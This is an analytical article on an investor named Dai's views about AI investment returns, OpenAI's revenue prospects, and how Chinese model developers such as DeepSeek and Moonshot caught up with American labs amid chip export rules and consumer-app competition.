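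Dai expected the remedy to be slow. Factories built around steam engines ran their machines from one central shaft. Electric motors let manufacturers spread the machines out and eventually build assembly lines, but only after they reorganised the work. Dai thought adapting companies to AI could similarly take a decade. If so, weak returns in 2026 would not show that the technology had failed, but they could still ruin investors who needed the money sooner.

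### The forecast for OpenAI

The exact wording of Dai's forecast for OpenAI's revenue is unclear. Yopedia records that he had predicted a decline, while StationLM's transcript, which is badly garbled at this point, has him arguing that growth would be slow but gives no clear figure. He reasoned that ChatGPT had about a billion monthly users, about 5% of whom paid. The people most willing to pay had probably joined already, and a price war with Google's Gemini would make it hard to convert the rest.

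At $20 a month, 50 million subscribers bring in $12 billion a year, close to the $13 billion that OpenAI earned in 2025, according to The Information. To earn $50 billion from subscriptions alone, OpenAI would need more than 200 million subscribers, or about a fifth of its users. On these numbers, Dai was right to be sceptical. At the time, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was joking that he would love to see people who bet against the company get burned (Fortune, 2025).

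Dai did not expect much from advertising either. He reasoned that sellers spend a fairly stable share of their online sales on advertisements, so ChatGPT would mostly take money from Google, Meta and TikTok. He thought new money would come from AI doing work that nobody could get done before. OpenAI itself projected only $2.4 billion in advertising revenue for 2026.

Dai had correctly forecast that subscriptions would slow and that advertising would develop more slowly than expected. But by mid-2026 he conceded that he had missed the growth in corporate programming, where companies were paying far more for agents than he had foreseen. This was a major oversight, because he had said new money would come from work but had based his forecast on consumers.

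OpenAI, by contrast, expects total revenue of $284 billion in 2030, about 22 times the 2025 figure, including $102 billion from advertising in ChatGPT, The Information reports. By Dai's reasoning, most of that advertising money would have to come from what sellers now pay Google, Meta and TikTok. OpenAI only began testing advertisements in February 2026, and that month the analyst Jim Chanos suggested that its projections might be "just guesses".

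Anthropic seems to have gained even more from the same demand. According to Yopedia's summary, Claude led in programming in January 2026 and Anthropic's revenue passed OpenAI's in March, although the summary garbles the company's name. It also says Dai expects Anthropic's revenue to reach $1 billion a month by the end of the year, but that figure must be an error, since OpenAI was already earning more than that in 2025.

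### Whose money is at risk

In Yopedia's summary, Dai observes that AI hardware makers were earning enormous profits by mid-2026, while the return to the companies buying tokens was still unproven. The hardware makers' profits don't show whether the spending on AI will pay off, because they come from that spending. He also noted that cloud companies such as Amazon were raising capital to build data centres, which left them less time to show a return.

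In December 2025 Dai distinguished good bubbles from bad ones. In a good bubble, he said, people bet on a very different future and leave useful inventions and infrastructure behind even if they lose their money. In a bad one they bet that things will stay as they are, as buyers of Chinese flats and American mortgage debt once did. He also said the losers in a good bubble are professionals, such as venture capitalists and founders, who can afford it. AI still meets the first condition for a good bubble, but it meets the one about losers less well, since anyone with a brokerage account can buy shares in Amazon, and Dai mentioned in the same conversation that two Chinese model developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, were about to go public.

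## Chinese and American models, and the contest for Chinese users

At the end of 2024, Dai doubted that Chinese developers could keep up with American ones, although his firm owned part of one Chinese developer. A year later, in the conversation that StationLM transcribed, he recalled that the Chinese developers had been far behind American companies in chips, data and money. After o1 arrived, companies that already had too few chips for training would also need chips to answer users' questions.

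He said other common reasons for pessimism at the time were the assumptions that the best researchers were in Silicon Valley and that the American laboratories were spending so much that nobody could catch them.

### What surprised him in 2025

DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, in January 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes it as rivalling o1 at one-thirtieth of the cost. Nvidia's shares fell nearly 17% in one day, a loss of close to $600 billion, according to Caixin's *Why ByteDance Matters More Than DeepSeek in the Global AI Race* (2026). Moonshot's Kimi K2 followed in mid-2025. When the host of 科技早知道 asked Dai what he had failed to foresee, he put the speed of this progress first.

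He had also not expected Chinese models to displace Meta's Llama as the standard open-weight models. Download figures support his view that they have, but most of the credit belongs to Alibaba, a very large company rather than a start-up. Although its Qwen models receive less attention abroad than DeepSeek's, they have overtaken Llama both in total downloads and as the models developers most often adapt, according to Interconnects. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* counts more than 113,000 models built on Qwen by mid-2025, against 27,000 for Llama and 6,000 for DeepSeek.

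Dai thought R1 meant that more exceptional Chinese teams were likely to follow DeepSeek, because such a team usually comes out of a large pool of good ones. He considered this a safer inference than the one people made for a while, that DeepSeek was unique and China would never have another company like it.

### Why he thinks Chinese developers caught up

Dai's first explanation was that the leaders made incremental progress in 2025, which is easier for a follower to match than another leap like GPT-3.5. He also thought the two sides drew on much the same people, since researchers at DeepSeek and Moonshot had often been at university with researchers at the American laboratories. Methods spread between them, and he repeated the Silicon Valley saying that there are no secrets. A follower can then skip most of the failed experiments. If a leader tries ten designs and one works, a company that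 learns which one has to pay to test only that design.

Distillation saves more, and Dai accepted that it had helped Chinese developers a good deal. But he said they were also inventing their own methods, mostly to cut costs, and gave two examples.

The first is DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention (MLA). When a language model writes, it refers back to every earlier token. To avoid repeating work, it stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for each token in each layer. In a long conversation these fill the chip's memory and limit how many people it can serve. With MLA, the model stores one short compressed list and works out the keys and values from that. DeepSeek-V2, which introduced the method in May 2024, has 128 attention heads with 128 numbers each, so ordinary keys and values would take 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. MLA stores 576, about 57 times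 fewer. The savings helped start a price war among Chinese developers. Dai says he noticed MLA at the time and took it as a sign that American companies might have something to learn from Chinese ones.

His other example, Moonshot's work on the Muon optimizer, is less clear-cut. An optimizer is the rule that turns a model's errors in training into changes to its parameters. The usual one, AdamW, adjusts each parameter separately, while Muon treats a layer's parameters as a matrix. If the accumulated correction is M = UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the strength of the correction in each direction, Muon applies roughly UVᵀ, so every direction gets a step of similar size and a few strong ones do not dominate. Keller Jordan, a researcher in the United States, introduced Muon with several collaborators in 2024 and tested it on small models. Moonshot made it work on large ones, reported needing about half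 as much computation as with AdamW, and used a more stable version to train Kimi K2. Moonshot's work was real research, but it also shows a method spreading from America to China, which was another part of Dai's explanation.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* raises a serious difficulty for the argument from invention. A new method helps a company with few chips catch up only if it helps that company more than it helps richer rivals. DeepSeek and Moonshot published their methods, so a laboratory with ten times the chips can adopt them and keep its tenfold lead. If the leaders' effective computing power (chips multiplied by the efficiency of their methods) grows tenfold a year, a developer with a tenth of the chips and equally good methods would be a year behind. If the real lag is much shorter, followers must have advantages that leaders cannot share, such as distillation and skipped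 experiments. These probably explain more of the catching up than MLA or Muon does.

### How large the gap was in late 2026

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag of each major open-weight release as the number of days between a publicly available closed model first reaching the same score on a common index and the open model's weights becoming public. R1 was 130 days behind. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, was 95 days behind, and its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November.

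These figures support Dai's optimism. In early December, Moonshot's model was the best open-weight model in the world, and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about three months behind it. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that, at launch, the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked K3.1 Pro above every model except Claude Opus 5.5. He thought no open-weight model had ever scored so well relative to frontier models.

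However, Raschka puts Llama 3.1, Meta's largest model of July 2024, only 71 days behind the leading models. So six months before R1, an American open-weight model was closer to the leaders than R1 would be. Chinese companies took over the open-weight field in 2025, but it is harder to show that they brought it closer to the frontier.

Other tests show larger gaps. Epoch AI put the average lag at three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. In cybersecurity the lag was six to seven months, according to Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*. The best open-weight model in that paper was GLM-5.3, from Zhipu (now called Z.ai abroad). *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, puts the lag at four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, down from six to ten for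 most of 2025.

The size of the gap seems to depend a lot on the test. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, found open models four to six months behind on public benchmarks but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can prepare for a public test, deliberately or not, and a model trained on a rival's answers may do well on familiar kinds of questions but worse on new ones. Dai based his claim that performance was very close largely on public benchmarks. Still, open models have become more useful. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* concludes that R1 saw little valuable use, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 do real work in programming and as agents.

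These figures give only a rough measure of the gap between China and America, because they leave out closed Chinese models, such as ByteDance's best, and any models American laboratories have not released.

A lag of the same number of months also leaves a model further behind than it used to. Dai had said that incremental progress gave followers their chance, but in 2026 the leaders sped up. With METR's time horizons doubling every 3.6 months, a model three months behind manages tasks a little over half as long as the leader's. At the seven-month doubling time that METR reported in early 2025, it would have managed tasks about three-quarters as long. Chinese developers have still done impressively to keep up with a faster field.

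### Chips, distillation and the view that computing power decides

The US government and American laboratories have moved against two things Chinese developers depended on. Chinese companies could not buy the best Nvidia chips, but they could rent them in data centres elsewhere in Asia. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop these rentals. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security said it wanted to prevent companies from using remote access to get around export restrictions (BIS, 2026).

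The rule requires a licence for advanced chips when the exporter knows they will go to a data centre supplying "significant" computing power to China-based companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's score is roughly its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100, the standard chip of 2023, scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. DeepSeek trained the base model for R1 on 2,048 chips with the same score, nearly three times the limit. The rule counts data centres networked to act as one as a single total, so operators cannot easily avoid it by dividing the work among them. Operators already serving Chinese companies above the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

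Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects that interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Even if each new model were as good as before, the longer wait would let Moonshot fall further behind between releases. If its models continued to appear 64 days behind, the lag would grow to about eight months before the next release with a six-month interval, or about fourteen months with a one-year interval.

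OpenAI and Anthropic have made distillation harder. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that the companies' blocks and the new rule are delaying Z.ai's GLM-5.5. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* is even more pessimistic. The coming year should therefore show how much of China's progress came from its own research. So far, Dai and his critics have had to argue about this from indirect evidence.

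Some of the strongest support for the opposing view comes from DeepSeek itself. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, was quoted in July 2026 as saying that computing power decides the race, though nobody has confirmed that he said it. He had made a similar point on the record in a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 暗涌 (Waves), saying that DeepSeek's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips. In that interview he was also less confident about Chinese efficiency than many foreign commentators became in 2025. He estimated that even the best Chinese developers needed about four times the computing power to get the same result, with half of the disadvantage coming from model design and training and half from less efficient use of data.

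Moonshot's success illustrates his point. Three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July 2026, it stopped taking new subscriptions because it lacked the computing power to serve more users. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) suggests that publishing the weights was a sensible response, since other companies could then run the model on their own machines. That spreads the model, but Moonshot may earn little from customers who use it through other companies.

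### Zhu Xiaohu's case against model start-ups

Zhu Xiaohu of GSR Ventures has been the Chinese investor most opposed to Dai's bet. In March 2024 he told Zhang Xiaojun that he did not want to invest in China's model start-ups because they had high valuations but no data or customers of their own. He also said that each generation of models would cost far more than the last, and that open-weight models would erase any lead gained from that spending. He preferred applications that could earn revenue immediately.

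Zhu underestimated what Chinese teams could build. In February 2025 he told Zhang that DeepSeek had almost made him believe in AGI, and that he would invest if it ever raised money. He is also not a neutral critic of Moonshot, since his firm was one of the Recurrent AI investors that began the arbitration against Moonshot's founder.

His commercial argument has lasted better, and Dai's own views strengthen it. Dai does not accept that selling more tokens will make the sellers richer. He compares them to internet providers, whose customers now use far more data for much the same monthly fee, while most of the new money goes to companies that sell things over the connection. He makes the same point about Spotify, whose listeners hear perhaps a hundred times more music than they used to buy on records and may pay less for it. He also holds that a model commands a price per token for only about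 a year. If he is right on both counts, a company like Moonshot has to keep paying for new models just to stay in business.

Moonshot can charge a good price for now. According to Willison, K3.1 Pro costs $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 but the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Now that the model's weights are public, other hosts can try to undercut Moonshot. An early investor such as ZhenFund, which bought in at an angel-round price, could still do very well. Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, so there is a market for shares in model developers that have yet to make a profit.

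### Competing with ByteDance for users

Dai is much more cautious about consumer apps. In the early years of the smartphone, he said, people had empty time on their phones, and companies such as Instagram and Snapchat filled it. Now that this time is taken, a new AI app has to win it from Instagram, TikTok or Douyin (TikTok's Chinese counterpart), which are already very good at holding people's attention.

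ByteDance owns TikTok and Douyin and makes the chatbot Doubao, so an AI start-up that advertises on Douyin is paying a competitor. ByteDance also has more money than any start-up and more experience buying advertisements. Dai said start-ups cannot outbid the big companies for users ("买不过大厂").

His alternative is to have a product ready when models first make it possible. He named ChatGPT, Midjourney, the programming tool Cursor and Manus as examples. People were so surprised by what these could do that they told others, which cost the companies little. The host, who was building an AI browser, thought a good product would also need a new way of reaching people, and that nobody had found one yet.

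Moonshot first tried to win users by advertising Kimi heavily in 2024. The company claimed 36 million monthly users for that November. The Chinese tracker Aicpb, which counted only the app, gave Kimi about 13 million and Doubao about 60 million. Fu's *Subsidies Can't Buy Loyalty* compares the contest with China's earlier cash-burning battles over food delivery and ride-hailing, and argues that the large companies' content gives them an advantage that Kimi would struggle to match. Moonshot suspended its campaigns in February 2025. *Moonshot AI Halts Advertising Campaigns Amid DeepSeek Craze* (zhangxinyue, 2025) says the excitement over DeepSeek was bringing Kimi users without advertising, so Moonshot had less need to pay for them. This also gave Moonshot a convenient reason to stop spending on a contest it was losing.

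DeepSeek's early success seemed to prove Dai right. The Chinese data firm QuestMobile estimated that DeepSeek's app had 194 million monthly users in March 2025, compared with Doubao's 116 million, after a launch that relied on the quality of R1. But by September Doubao had 172 million and DeepSeek had fallen to 145 million. This suggests that a remarkable product can win a huge audience in weeks, but that ByteDance is better at keeping one. DeepSeek did not try very hard to keep its users, though, so a start-up more interested in consumers might have done better.

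Dai's advice suits companies that need paying customers more than a mass audience. In July 2026, a better model brought Moonshot more paying customers than it could serve. But Moonshot may not have relied only on word of mouth. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that the October launch of K3.1 Pro took place amid allegations about paid influencers.

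### Selling abroad from the first day

Dai thinks Chinese founders are now well prepared to look for users abroad, which they have good reason to do if ByteDance makes it so hard to win consumers in China. The last generation of Chinese internet companies often depended on local conditions, such as dense cities and cheap delivery, but an agent that writes research reports or a tool that makes videos does much the same job in China, Japan, the United States or Brazil. He also thinks Chinese founders have better taste in design than they used to, and that their best-proven strength is marketing abroad. He cited TikTok, the video editor CapCut, the shopping app Temu and Tencent's mobile games.

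Dai advises Chinese startups against starting with software for large American companies, which may distrust a Chinese supplier and whose needs a newcomer is unlikely to understand. Individual professionals who choose their own tools are easier to reach. He even calls general-purpose products for such people a blind spot of Silicon Valley. That seems inconsistent with his own examples, since ChatGPT, Midjourney and Cursor are all American and all won over individual users first.

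He made this optimism conditional on the wider environment not changing fundamentally. Meta agreed to buy Manus two days before the episode came out, and the deal seemed to be strong support for his argument until Beijing ordered it reversed. Chinese founders can still offer their products worldwide from the first day, but they can be much less sure of being allowed to sell their companies.
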